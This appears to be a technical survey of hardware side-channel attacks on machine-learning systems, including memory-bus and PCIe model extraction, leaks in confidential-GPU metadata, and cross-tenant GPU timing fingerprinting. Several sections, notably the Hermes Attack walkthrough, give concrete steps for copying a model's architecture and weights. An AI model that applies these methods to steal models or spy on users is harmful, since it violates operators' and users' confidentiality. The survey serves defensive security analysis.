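For a 3×3 filter with stride 1 and one row of padding, nine filter positions cover a pixel in the middle of the image, but only four cover a pixel in the corner. For a 5×5 filter with two rows of padding, the counts are 25 and nine. As the attacker moves the 1 inward from the edge, the count stops changing after one pixel for the 3×3 filter and after two for the 5×5. This ignores biases and ReLU, and pruning lowers the counts. The attacker can therefore estimate the filter's width without knowing how many of its weights are zero.

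### DeepSniffer and the GPU

GPU caches absorb part of the memory traffic, so Hua and colleagues' assumption that all the data crosses the memory bus doesn't hold on GPUs. GPU software may also split one layer into several kernels or choose different kernels for similar layers. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) dealt with these problems by training a model to recognise layers from imperfect measurements.

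Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who has physical access to a device such as a car's computer and can see addresses on the GPU's memory bus but not data. The attacker also watches PCIe for the messages that mark the start and end of each kernel. For every kernel, the attacker records its duration, how much it reads and writes, the ratio of its input to its output, and how much earlier the data it depends on was produced. Hu and colleagues fed these measurements to a type of neural network used in speech recognition. The network infers the sequence of layers from the kernels, as it would infer words from sounds, using the fact that some layers usually follow others.

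Hu and colleagues trained and validated their model on 8,500 randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known ones. They measured error as the number of layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers. The error was 4.0% for ResNet-34, 6.8% for ResNet-152 and 14.4% for NASNet, a large, complicated network. When they classified each kernel without considering its neighbours, they got about 30% wrong on average.

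The dimensions were less exact. Hu and colleagues estimated them from ReLU kernels, which on their GPU had to fetch almost all of their input from memory. For the first layer of ResNet-18, the one in the worked example, they estimated 803,008 outputs, while the true number is 802,816. None of the eight filters in the table gives exactly 803,008 outputs, so the attacker has to accept approximate matches. Hu and colleagues picked four plausible sets of dimensions at random, without trying to find the true one, and built a substitute network from each.

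The substitutes were still useful for attacking the original. Hu and colleagues used them to make adversarial examples, images with small changes meant to make a network give a particular wrong answer. These fooled ResNet-18 in 75.9% of attempts, compared with 43% for examples made with larger ResNets and 14.6% to 25.5% for examples made with unrelated networks. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing the right family. Hu and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, guessing that the victim is ResNet-18 and downloading the published design.

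Hu and colleagues took the read and write volumes and kernel times from an NVIDIA K40's own performance counters, not from a probe on the memory bus. Measurements from a real probe would probably be noisier, although the method seems able to tolerate some noise. When they increased random errors in the measurements from 5% to 30%, the layer error rose from 8% to 16%.

### Counting reads inside the chip

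Weerasena and Mishra narrowed the possible structures for AlexNet to one, but used measurements from inside the accelerator. They studied dataflow accelerators, in which neighbouring arithmetic units pass values to each other so the chip doesn't have to fetch them again. The filter's shape determines how many new values the units need in each cycle.

In one of Weerasena and Mishra's designs, each unit keeps its weight while inputs move past. The number of cycles needed to finish a row of outputs gives the row's width, and the number of new inputs in the second cycle helps reveal the stride. For AlexNet's second layer, they started with nine combinations of filter width and number of filters. They needed detailed counts for only the first 27 of about 11.2 million cycles, plus the totals for the whole layer. Only the correct combination, 256 filters of 5×5, passed every check. The 10×10 filter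 that Hua and colleagues couldn't exclude would have needed 17.5 pixels of padding.

In simulations of six accelerators, the attack found exactly one structure for each of four networks, including the 16-layer VGG-16 and the 28-layer YOLOv2. Weerasena and Mishra also built two of the accelerators on a reprogrammable chip and got the same result. The attacker must know the accelerator's design, how it assigns work to its units, and the size of the first input. The attack can't directly handle sparse layers.

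The attacker also needs far better access than a memory-bus probe provides, because the detailed counts come from wires between the chip's internal buffer and its arithmetic units. In the hardware tests, Weerasena and Mishra built malicious counting circuits, known as hardware Trojans, into the accelerator. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) treats attackers who can reach only off-chip parts separately from those who can attack the chip itself or insert Trojans. The 2023 result requires the second, more powerful kind of attacker, so it doesn't show that someone probing the external memory bus could narrow AlexNet to fewer than 24 candidates.

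### Memory inside the package and fused kernels

Changes in hardware have made the original attack harder in data centres. The K40's memory chips sit next to the GPU on a circuit board, where a probe can reach the wires. The H100's main memory is inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package without breaking it. Memory wires remain accessible on many edge devices, and in a server they still carry any part of the model kept in host memory. An observer on PCIe can attempt a similar reconstruction from packets.

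Caches have grown as well. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the output of ResNet's first layer takes up about 3.2 MB, which is too large for the K40's 1.5 MB cache but fits easily in the H100's 50 MB cache. If the next layer reads the data from the cache, the read that marks the layer boundary may never appear on the memory bus.

Software also avoids memory traffic by fusing kernels, combining several operations into one program that keeps intermediate results on the chip. Fusing a convolution with the ReLU that follows it removes the separate ReLU kernel that Hu and colleagues used to estimate dimensions, so the observer sees one larger operation with its overall input, weights and output. Fused attention kernels in language models similarly avoid writing out the large table of scores that compares each token with the others.

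It is less clear how much this protects against an attacker who expects it. Mindgard, an AI security company, describes work in which a compiler made DeepSniffer-style attacks less effective by changing the kernels. But a classifier trained on one set of kernels would naturally do worse on another, and an attacker with the same compiler could retrain it. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that fusing and splitting layers as a defence enlarged the attacker's search only moderately, because the volumes and other basic measurements still carried information.

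They also found that adding random traffic often fails as a defence. A layer's true traffic volume stays the same from run to run, so an attacker can average out the noise or subtract a known constant. They needed at most 60,000 runs to defeat the defences they studied, which they estimated would take eight to ten hours on a real chip. Oblivious memory, which hides the addresses, offers stronger protection but adds more overhead.

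### Transformers with published designs

The equations are simpler for a transformer, the design behind most large language models. Most of its weights are in matrix multiplications. If a multiplication processes $n$ tokens, and takes $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers per token and produces $d_{\text{out}}$, the volumes are

$$V_{\text{in}}=n\,d_{\text{in}}, \qquad V_{\text{w}}=d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}, \qquad V_{\text{out}}=n\,d_{\text{out}}$$

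With three equations and three unknowns, there is only one positive solution:

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{in}}V_{\text{out}}}{V_{\text{w}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{in}}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{in}}V_{\text{w}}}{V_{\text{out}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{out}}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{w}}V_{\text{out}}}{V_{\text{in}}}}$$

For example, a layer that reads 33,554,432 inputs and 234,881,024 weights and writes 117,440,512 outputs is processing 4,096 tokens, with 8,192 numbers per token going in and 28,672 coming out. The observer must see all three volumes to work this out, and caches and fused kernels often prevent that. The attacks described above used convolutional networks, and Mohammadi and colleagues still list threats to transformers as a direction for future research.

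Many of these models are open-weight, and their developers publish the number of layers and the size of each matrix along with the weights. If a hospital runs such a model unchanged, an observer who recovers its dimensions learns at most which model the hospital chose. Identifying a known model takes much less information than reconstructing an unknown design. *EZClone* (2023) reports identifying all 36 image-recognition architectures in a public software library with 100% accuracy, using as few as three measurements from GPU execution profiles. If all 36 are equally likely, identifying one takes $\log_2 36$, or about 5.2, bits of information.

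*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) distinguishes theft of a model's architecture from theft of its learned weights or its behaviour. If a company trains a public model further on private data, its investment is in the new weights, and the memory addresses accessed during ordinary dense execution don't reveal them. Address leakage is a greater risk to a developer that keeps its architecture secret.

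A published design can also help someone who wants to spy on users. An observer who knows the matrix sizes can work out the prompt's length from the input volume during prefill. In the 80-layer model from the earlier KV cache calculation, each token adds 327,680 bytes to the cache, and ordinary attention reads the whole cache at every decode step. For a single request, an observer who could isolate those reads could divide their volume by 327,680 to find the number of tokens so far. If the server processes several requests together, the same calculation gives only their combined length. Sparse attention reads only parts of the cache, so the volume would indicate the length less directly.

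## PCIe traffic with and without encryption

A probe on an unencrypted PCIe bus can reveal an entire network, rather than just its shape as a probe on a memory bus can, because the host has to send the accelerator every weight and command. *Hermes Attack*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, showed that someone who records this traffic can rebuild a working copy of the model. Encryption prevents that, but an observer can still see the lengths and times of transfers and some of the driver's bookkeeping.

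### Copying a model from unencrypted traffic

The attack concerns companies that sell a machine containing a model, such as a surveillance system, and charge a yearly licence fee. A customer who has the machine can fit a PCIe analyser between the host and the GPU. Zhu and colleagues assume that the host and the GPU are each well protected, which leaves only the bus open to attack.

To prepare, the attacker runs known models on the same type of GPU, records the traffic and compares it with the log from NVIDIA's profiling tool. This produces a database of the byte patterns that mark commands, the kernels each type of layer uses, and the places in a launch command where settings such as the stride appear. The attacker then records the target model's traffic while the model processes a single image.

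The recorded traffic is jumbled because the GPU gets commands and data by sending read requests to host memory, and replies to different requests can arrive out of order. Each reply carries the tag of its request, and replies to the same request stay in order. The attacker therefore joins replies with the same tag and sorts the joined replies by the order of the requests.

Most of the traffic is useless to the attacker. When a small digit-recognition network processed one image on a GeForce GT 730, Zhu and colleagues had to search 1,077,756 packets for the roughly 20,000 that contained commands to copy data to the GPU or launch a kernel. Each command starts with a header of nine four-byte words, which include its type, its size and a GPU memory address. A large command can fill thousands of packets, with unrelated packets in between, so the attacker follows consecutive memory addresses until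 the collected data reaches the size given in the header.

The attacker can now rebuild the model's architecture. Before launching a kernel, the host copies its machine code to the GPU, and the launch command includes the address of that code. The attacker looks up the code in the database to identify the layer type. The launch command also includes the addresses where the kernel reads its input and writes its output. If one kernel writes to an address and another reads from it, the two layers are connected. Settings such as filter width and stride are at known positions in the launch command, though the positions vary between GPUs.

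The weights cross the bus as plain numbers, but the attacker has to work out which layer each block belongs to. The GPU often copies a block to a new address before using it, and the software may then reuse the old address for other data. The attacker therefore traces each kernel launch back to the copy, then to the original transfer. For very large blocks, the command doesn't include the size, so the attacker calculates it from the layer's shape. A layer of 3×3 filters with 512 input and 512 output channels has $3 \times 3 \times 512 \times 512 = 2{,}359{,}296$ weights, or about 9.4 MB in 32-bit numbers.

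Zhu and colleagues tested three networks on each of three GPUs: the GT 730, the GTX 1080 Ti and the RTX 2080 Ti. They measured accuracy on 10,000 test images.

| Network | Weights and biases | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit network | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5–11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11–17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6–10 minutes |

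The copies lacked dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training and do nothing during inference. The recording doesn't reveal training settings such as the learning rate either.

The analyser's memory limited the attack. It could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and the traffic from a larger version of VGG16, with about 500 MB of weights, slightly exceeded that. Zhu and colleagues suggest using an analyser with 64 GB or capturing the model a few layers at a time. The recording also has to include the host loading the weights, because the GPU doesn't need to fetch them again if the model fits in its memory.

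### What encryption takes away

Every stage after the sorting depends on reading payloads, which contain the command headers, the machine code, the GPU addresses and the weights. If the host encrypts the payloads with AES-GCM and never repeats an IV, the same kernel looks different each time it crosses the bus, so the attacker can't look it up in a database. Zhu and colleagues name encryption as the first possible defence, but note that ordinary GPUs at the time had no hardware for it.

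The sorting would still work because the tags are in the packet headers, and the lengths of transfers would still be visible. If the software copies each layer's weights separately, an observer can divide the length of each copy by the size of one weight to get the layer's weight count. The first convolutional layer of ResNet-20 has 432 weights, which take up 1,728 bytes as 32-bit numbers. The observer would be in much the same position as someone watching a memory bus, who has to infer layer shapes from the amount of data transferred and never sees the weights.

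### How a confidential GPU moves data

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with the H100. It relies on a CPU TEE, which gives the customer a protected virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host software doesn't have. The customer's programs and the GPU driver run inside the protected machine, and the GPU cannot read its private memory directly. A copy to the GPU therefore takes four steps:

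1. Software in the protected machine encrypts the data.
2. It places the encrypted data in a staging buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read and alter.
3. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the data over PCIe by DMA.
4. The copy engine checks the data for tampering and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.

Copies to the host follow the same route in reverse.

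The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret when the system starts and derive session keys from it. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100. Eight copy engines account for 32 of them, since each engine has separate keys for user programs and the driver in each direction. The IV changes with every message, so the host can't record an encrypted message and successfully send it again later.

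The data is in plaintext once it reaches the GPU's memory. Yang, Sonji and Jog explain in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that this design assumes nobody can tap memory chips stacked inside the GPU package. A firewall on the GPU keeps the host's software out. Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by trying to read the entire 16 MB address range that a host normally uses to reach the GPU's control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 reads, or about 0.02%, returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do.

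### What the host can still see

The host can watch the staging buffers, so it can tell when data is copied and roughly how much encrypted data each copy contains. Gu and colleagues looked for further leaks along six data paths between the protected machine and the GPU. They used one H100 at a time and modified the drivers to log what passed through them.

| Data path | What stays exposed | Gu and colleagues' assessment | Proposed fix |
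|---|---|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls from driver to GPU | Queue addresses, positions and message headers | Reveals call activity; host can reorder, repeat or drop calls | Encrypt the metadata too |
| Driver's small memory transfers | Time taken, which depends on size | Potential timing channel | Constant-time handling or random noise |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that advances with each fault | Low risk, because faults are rare | None |
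| Unified memory, which gives CPU and GPU one address space | Queue and completion signals of the channel that sets it up | Reveals those fields; partial risk of tampering | Encrypt the fields |
| Erasure of freed GPU memory | Erase commands and completion signals | Host can watch erasures and alter the signals | Stronger protection of the channel |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs | Unknown | Unknown, because the software is closed | None |

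The remote procedure calls go to a small control processor on the GPU, which handles tasks such as initialisation and resource management. The driver encrypts only the contents of each call, so the host can read the address of every slot in the queue, the pointers to the next slots in use, each call's sequence number and the number of slots it occupies. Gu and colleagues say that the host can infer the type of a call occupying more than one slot "with high accuracy", though they don't give a figure, and the type of a management call alone would reveal little, if anything, about the model.

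The erase commands may reveal more about the job. The driver signs them but doesn't encrypt them, and each one has to specify which memory to erase, so the host could learn when a job frees GPU memory and probably how much. Serving software usually reserves its memory once and keeps it, so in practice the host might learn little more than when the job ended and how much memory it had reserved.

Weights, training data and prompts travel on the CUDA path, the one Gu and colleagues couldn't inspect. They saw CUDA fetch keys for encrypted copying, but could only speculate about how it used them. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB to the host from a B200, one of NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs, while monitoring the decryption software, which processed 8.44 GiB in 17,505 calls. This is good evidence that bulk data is encrypted, but it doesn't show whether CUDA also encrypts all the queue pointers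 and completion signals that accompany the data.

Gu and colleagues conclude in their slides for the MLSys 2026 conference that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

### The 4,394 timed transfers

The timing channel in the table concerns small transfers that the driver makes to manage the GPU, so it does not measure the model. Normally, the driver can reach GPU memory through a window on the PCIe bus. Confidential mode blocks that window, so the driver has to send a remote procedure call to have the GPU's control processor copy the data through a staging buffer.

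Gu and colleagues logged every such transfer during the lifetime of one protected machine, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of that time was the fixed overhead of the call. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer, so an observer who saw only the duration could tell a large transfer from a small one.

Even if all 4,394 transfers had been 4,096 bytes long, they would have totalled about 18 MB, whereas a model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 2 GB. Gu and colleagues also did not try to infer a model, a prompt or any other secret from the transfer durations. They obtained the durations by intercepting the transfers, but a hostile host would have to estimate them by watching the call queue.

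An observer with a bus probe could estimate a transfer's size by counting packets, without timing it. At 512 bytes per packet, a 4,096-byte transfer needs at least eight packets, while an 8-byte transfer needs only one. The timing channel is more relevant to host software, which can't see individual packets, but such software might also get the size by checking how much of the staging buffer has changed. Constant-time handling would hide the size from an observer who can only measure time, but not from one who can count bytes.

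### Estimating a model and a prompt from encrypted copies

Bulk copies take a different route from the driver's control transfers, but their timing follows a similar pattern. The times below are calculated from the throughput that Asad and Grunseid measured on a confidential B200.

| Size of copy | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| 4 KB | 32 µs |
| 64 KB | 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 53 µs |
| 1 MB | 145 µs |
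| 64 MB | 7 ms |

At four bytes per token, a 1,024-token prompt takes up 4 KB and a 16,384-token prompt takes up 64 KB. The second is 16 times as long but takes only about 10% longer to copy, so copying time reveals very little about prompt length.

Packet lengths could reveal much more. The length field in a PCIe header counts four-byte words, the same size as a token ID. If CUDA copied one prompt on its own and didn't round up the size, an observer with a probe could subtract the authentication tag and count the prompt's tokens almost exactly. Nobody outside NVIDIA appears to have published whether the driver rounds up such copies. Serving software may also combine several prompts in one copy, which would reveal only their total length. A training job's minibatches would be exposed similarly to those in the IPU example.

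The model's size is harder to hide. In Asad and Grunseid's test, each decryption call handled about 517 KB, which matches the size of the staging buffer. A 2 GB model would need about 3,900 such pieces, so an observer who miscounted by one would misjudge the size by only about 0.03%. That may be precise enough to identify an open-weight model's family and number format, although a privately retrained version would be the same size as the original.

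Loading time is a much worse guide because it depends heavily on the loading software. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter language model, onto a B300 GPU in confidential-computing mode with the default software. A loader that used several encrypted channels at once took 8.4 seconds for the same weights.

Confidential mode may also make the trace easier to read. Software on an ordinary GPU can overlap copies to save time, but Yin and Wang found that a single program's copies on a confidential GPU effectively run one at a time. With confidential mode on, small copies took about 40 µs each whether the program used one queue or 16. With it off, the time per copy fell from 17 to 13 µs as the number of queues increased. Copies that don't overlap should be easier for an observer to separate, although Yin and Wang studied speed and did not test this.

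### Whether the host can count kernel launches

The number of kernel launches hints at how many layers a model has, but published accounts differ on how launches reach a confidential GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch took about 12 µs longer in confidential mode, which they attribute to encrypted calls to the GPU's control processor. If every launch makes such a call, the host could count launches from the readable sequence numbers that Gu and colleagues found.

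According to Yang and colleagues, requests to the GPU pass control from the protected machine to the host's hypervisor, which would also let the host count them. But Gu and colleagues found that CUDA launches kernels with little involvement from the driver they were monitoring. If so, launches might not appear in the readable call queue. Launching a known number of kernels and checking the queue from the host could settle this.

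Each launch takes longer in confidential mode, which gives operators a reason to make fewer of them. In Asad and Grunseid's model of a decode step, launching all 181 kernels separately took 2.6 milliseconds without confidential mode and 6.4 with it. When they recorded the step once and replayed it with a single command, it took 2.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.6 with it. Replaying the step this way also hides the launch count, but not the timing of the steps.

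### Blackwell and the links between GPUs

Blackwell GPUs made confidential computing faster in several respects, but up to mid-2026 their traffic with the host still went through staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid observed this on the B200, and Yin and Wang on the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000. Gu and colleagues cite NVIDIA's release notes for driver 590, which document the buffers for both the H100's generation and Blackwell. Host software can therefore still watch encrypted copies arrive in shared memory. Gu and colleagues' detailed findings on queue metadata come from the H100, so someone would need to repeat their tests on Blackwell to learn which of those leaks remain.

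The bigger change is for jobs that use several GPUs, which exchange activations or gradients over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's confidential mode for several GPUs encrypts PCIe but leaves NVLink in plaintext for speed. Blackwell can encrypt both. Someone probing NVLink could therefore read activations on the H100 system but would see only encrypted traffic on the Blackwell one.

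The amount of NVLink traffic still depends on the model and on how the software divides the model among GPUs. Yin and Wang note that the host runs the software that controls the NVLink switches on a B300 server, and that customers can't yet verify this software through attestation. A malicious operator might therefore be able to measure how much encrypted data passes between the GPUs. Neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid tested what an operator could learn from such measurements.

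### Encryption built into the PCIe link

A newer approach moves encryption from software into the PCIe hardware. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets as they leave one device and decrypts them as they reach another. A companion standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), covers how a protected machine establishes trust in a device, which Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* lists as one of the protocol's main functions. Once the protected machine has accepted a GPU, the GPU can read and write the machine's private memory directly, without staging buffers.

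This would hide much of what host software can see. The host could no longer watch encrypted data arrive in a shared buffer, and the driver could keep its queues in private memory. A person with a bus probe would lose less, because IDE leaves most of the packet header readable, including the length. According to Cadence, a chip-design company, each encrypted packet also has a readable prefix that identifies its stream and the set of keys in use. Gu and colleagues describe another marker, the T-bit, that identifies trusted traffic. These labels could help an observer pick out a confidential job's packets from other traffic on the same link.

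Direct access could also make addresses more informative. The packets that carry a job's data would point to wherever the data is in private memory, rather than all pointing to the same small area of shared memory as they do with staging buffers. If a job keeps part of its model in host memory, an observer might then be able to tell which part the GPU fetches and when.

PCIe 6.0's partial header encryption could prevent this, depending on the setting. The weakest setting hides an address only within a 256 KB block, so an observer could still easily tell two 10 MB sets of weights apart. The strongest hides it within a range larger than many servers' memory. In *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe* (2024), a post on Cadence's website, Kunal Chhabriya explains that the option also encrypts the fields that show which bytes of the first and last four-byte words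 a request uses. An observer would still know the request's length to within a few bytes.

The table compares what someone with a bus probe would see in each case. The two link-encryption columns describe what the standards allow, because the Blackwell tests used staging buffers.

| | No encryption | Staging buffers | Link encryption | Link encryption with partial header encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
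| Weights, data and prompts | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Packet length | Exact | Exact | Exact | Within a few bytes |
| Direction and time | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Memory address | Visible | Visible, but mostly points to the buffer | Visible | Partly hidden |
| Driver's queue metadata | Readable | Partly readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Stream number | None | None | Visible | Visible |

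Support for link encryption is arriving slowly. Gu and colleagues report that Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support, and that more of the trusted-device features are planned for later versions. Yin and Wang left link encryption for future work.

The standard has also needed corrections. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three flaws that could make a device accept old or incorrect data. The notice lists AMD and Intel as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. These flaws let an attacker interfere with traffic but don't change what someone can learn by watching it.

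### The lack of measurements on encrypted PCIe

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well an observer can identify a model, prompt length or output length from encrypted PCIe traffic. The estimates above for encrypted copies are therefore inferences from how the systems work. Gu and colleagues showed that some metadata and timing remain exposed, but did not use them to attack a running model. They say encryption makes the earlier attacks on memory and PCIe buses "more challenging", which is weaker than saying it stops them.

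Designers often exclude side channels from their threat models, which is one likely reason for the gap. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) assumes an attacker who can read all PCIe traffic, but excludes side-channel attacks and notes that NVIDIA does the same. In *ccAI*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) present a device that sits between the PCIe bus and an older accelerator and encrypts the accelerator's traffic. They also exclude side-channel attacks, although they list the length and address among the fields in every packet header.

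The closest measured evidence comes from network traffic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topic of a user's prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted network packets sent while a language model was answering. They tested 28 models and often scored above 98% on a measure that rewards a detector for finding the target topic without raising false alarms. Encryption therefore doesn't prevent this kind of inference in general.

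Their accuracy may not carry over to PCIe, though. A network packet carries pieces of text, so its size depends on the words. On PCIe, the GPU can return each token as a fixed-size ID, so long and short tokens look the same. The observer would have to rely on the number and timing of the tokens. A busy server also processes many requests in each decode step, which mixes their traces. If the GPU returned one four-byte ID per request, 32 simultaneous requests would produce 128 bytes at every step. An observer could work out the number of users from that total, but not which user had asked what.

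An observer may not need to see the packets to learn about a model. *USBSnoop* (2025) describes an earlier attack, Invisible Probe, in which delays on a network card that shared PCIe lanes with a GPU were enough to infer a model's architecture.

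## Timing by another tenant on the same GPU

A tenant sharing a GPU can learn about another tenant's job without seeing any of its traffic. The attacker can run a small program, time it thousands of times a second and note when it slows down. The slowdowns occur because two jobs that need the same hardware at the same moment delay each other, an effect called contention. Encryption doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker measures only their own program.

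The attacker still has to work out what the slowdowns mean. Beforehand, the attacker runs a list of candidate models on the same type of GPU, records the pattern of delays that each one causes, and trains a classifier on the recordings. Later, the classifier picks the candidate that best matches the victim's pattern. Researchers usually score this kind of identification, called fingerprinting, with the F1 score:

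$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For a given model, precision $P$ is the share of the attacker's guesses of that model that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of that model's runs that the attacker identifies. With 20 equally common models, random guessing would score about 5%, and even an attacker who always identified the right model would learn only $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information. All the model-fingerprinting tests described below used only victim models that were on the attacker's list.

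Two early attacks on shared GPUs relied on NVIDIA's monitoring tools. According to *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* by Kim, Lim and colleagues, Naghibijouybari and colleagues used memory reports and performance counters in *Rendered Insecure* (2018) to identify websites, recover keystrokes and infer the number of neurons in a small neural network. NVIDIA then restricted the counters to privileged users. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues got around the restriction by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine. Their program took turns on the GPU with a victim in another virtual machine, and they used the overhead of switching between the two to infer design settings of three networks during training. Most later attacks need only a clock, which is harder to restrict.

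### Taking turns

By default, an NVIDIA GPU runs one program at a time and switches between them. On three consumer GPUs, Kim and colleagues found that each turn, or time slice, lasted at most about 2 milliseconds. Their attack program is an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds. That is slightly too long for one slice, so the GPU runs most of the loop, gives the victim a turn, and then finishes the loop. The attacker's timer keeps running throughout, and each switch adds about 0.2 milliseconds, so in milliseconds

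$$t_{\text{measured}} \approx 2.5 + t_{\text{victim}} + 0.2$$

A reading of 4.5 milliseconds therefore means the victim used about 1.8 milliseconds of its turn. The loop rarely accesses memory, so a security tool that looks for unusual cache activity would probably miss it.

Kim and colleagues used these readings to identify which of 20 image-recognition networks a victim was training. VGG-13, for example, has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern takes longer to repeat. The attack achieved an average F1 score of 94.4% from a single pass through 4,000 images.

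The choice of training images made little difference. The average score was 94.8% when the victim used the same images as the attacker had used for preparation, and 94.0% when the victim used different ones. This fits the view that dense training mainly reveals the shape of the job. The images may still leave a trace that this test would miss, because the classifier was designed to recognise networks rather than differences between images.

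Other programs on the GPU made the attack much less reliable. Kim and colleagues ran one to three background programs alongside the victim. The average score was 85.9% when the number of background programs was the same during preparation and attack, but 67.7% when it changed, with a worst case of 50.2%. The number would often change on a busy shared GPU, though an attacker can prepare a classifier for each number and check how many programs are active with a standard NVIDIA tool.

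### Counting memory activations

Under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), programs run at the same time instead of taking turns, so they compete for memory directly. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) exploited this competition through a feature meant to make memory safer.

In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates one row of memory cells often enough to flip bits in neighbouring rows. GDDR6, a type of memory common in consumer GPUs, guards against this by counting activations in each section of a memory bank. When the count reaches a threshold, the memory refreshes the rows at risk. At a higher threshold, it blocks the section until the count falls. The count includes every tenant's accesses, so the attacker's reads slow down when the victim has been using the same section heavily.

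The attacker first has to find addresses in the same memory bank. Nazaraliyev and colleagues did this by reading pairs of addresses alternately and looking for pairs that took longer. Their program also discarded its cached data after each read so the next read would go to memory. It monitored 64 banks of an RTX 4060 at about 300,000 samples per second.

Across four GPUs, the F1 score for identifying one of 20 programs ranged from 88.6% to 95.4%. The programs were benchmarks and code samples, such as a single type of matrix multiplication, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would identify a whole language model.

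The attacker must also be running at the same time as the victim. The blocking is undetectable after about 3 microseconds, so an attacker who had to wait for a time slice would usually be too late to measure it. The standard for HBM3, memory made for data-centre chips, includes the same kind of protection, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested GDDR6 and the memory of a small embedded computer. They suggest that MIG might remove the leak by giving each tenant a separate memory controller.

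### What partitioning separates

MPS divides a GPU by quota, while MIG divides much of the hardware itself. The table shows what each separates, based mostly on *Veiled Pathways* by Miao, Zhang and colleagues.

| Resource | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Compute units | Divided by quota | Separate |
| GPU memory | Divided by quota | Separate |
| Main (L2) cache and memory controllers | Shared | Separate |
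| Image and video engines | Shared | Separate |
| PCIe bandwidth | Shared | Shared |
| Driver on the host | Shared | Shared, unless each tenant has a virtual machine with its own driver |

Some data-centre GPUs have a dedicated circuit for decoding JPEG files, and its level of activity can reveal details of a training job that uses it to prepare minibatches. A network that needs more computation per image processes fewer images per second, so the circuit is less busy. Miao and colleagues trained four networks on an A100 and found that those with more layers used the circuit less. Many programs also test the network after each epoch. Testing has no backward pass, so the network processes images faster and the circuit is busier. An observer can therefore see when each epoch ends and how long it took. Miao and colleagues show these patterns in graphs but don't report how often an attacker would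 identify the right network.

MIG would stop this, but its partitions still share PCIe bandwidth. Miao and colleagues split an A100 into seven partitions and timed copies from the host to one of them. The copying time rose roughly in proportion to the number of partitions copying data. They then ran 12 language models with CPU offloading in one partition and monitored the PCIe traffic from another. Their classifier identified the right model 93.75% of the time.

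That test used an NVIDIA function that reports PCIe throughput to ordinary users. NVIDIA could restrict the function, as it did with the performance counters, but an attacker could still time copies. In a separate test, a program in one partition deliberately sent a message to another partition by slowing that partition's copies, reaching 6,800 bits per second with a 3.3% error rate.

Offloading is the more important limit. The 12 models included BERT and GPT-2, which fit easily in the memory of a data-centre GPU. If the operator had kept them there, very little data would have crossed the bus during inference.

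### Memory barriers on the H100

In *Behind Bars*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, Gu, Levine and colleagues found a leak between MIG partitions that doesn't need offloading. (This is a different Gu from the one whose group examined the H100's encrypted data paths.) An earlier attack across partitions used a shared cache of address translations on GPUs of the A100's generation. It worked only while the victim was loading a model, and NVIDIA says the H100's generation fixes it.

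On the H100, each partition has its own part of the main cache. Gu and colleagues confirmed that ordinary reads and writes in one partition don't push out another's data. But they found that a memory barrier, an instruction that makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin, affects the cache in every partition. For a test program that did nothing except count, NVIDIA's profiling tool recorded fewer than 1,000 barriers when the neighbouring partition was idle, and about 194,000 when the neighbour issued them continuously from 512 threads.

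Launching a kernel also triggers barriers, and machine-learning jobs launch kernels frequently. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, launched about 19,000 kernels.

An attacker can't normally use the profiling tool, so Gu and colleagues looked for an effect on timing. They had thousands of threads read from the cache at once and averaged the times. When the other tenant launched kernels continuously, the average rose by about 0.7%, or roughly 11 clock cycles on a read of about 1,570. The timing of ordinary reads varies too much to detect this rise reliably. A sparsely documented read instruction, which seems to enforce a stricter order on memory operations, has much steadier timing and clearly shows whether the other tenant is launching kernels.

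Different language models launch kernels in different patterns. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces from each of 20 small models, varying the prompts, and used the traces to identify which model was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%.

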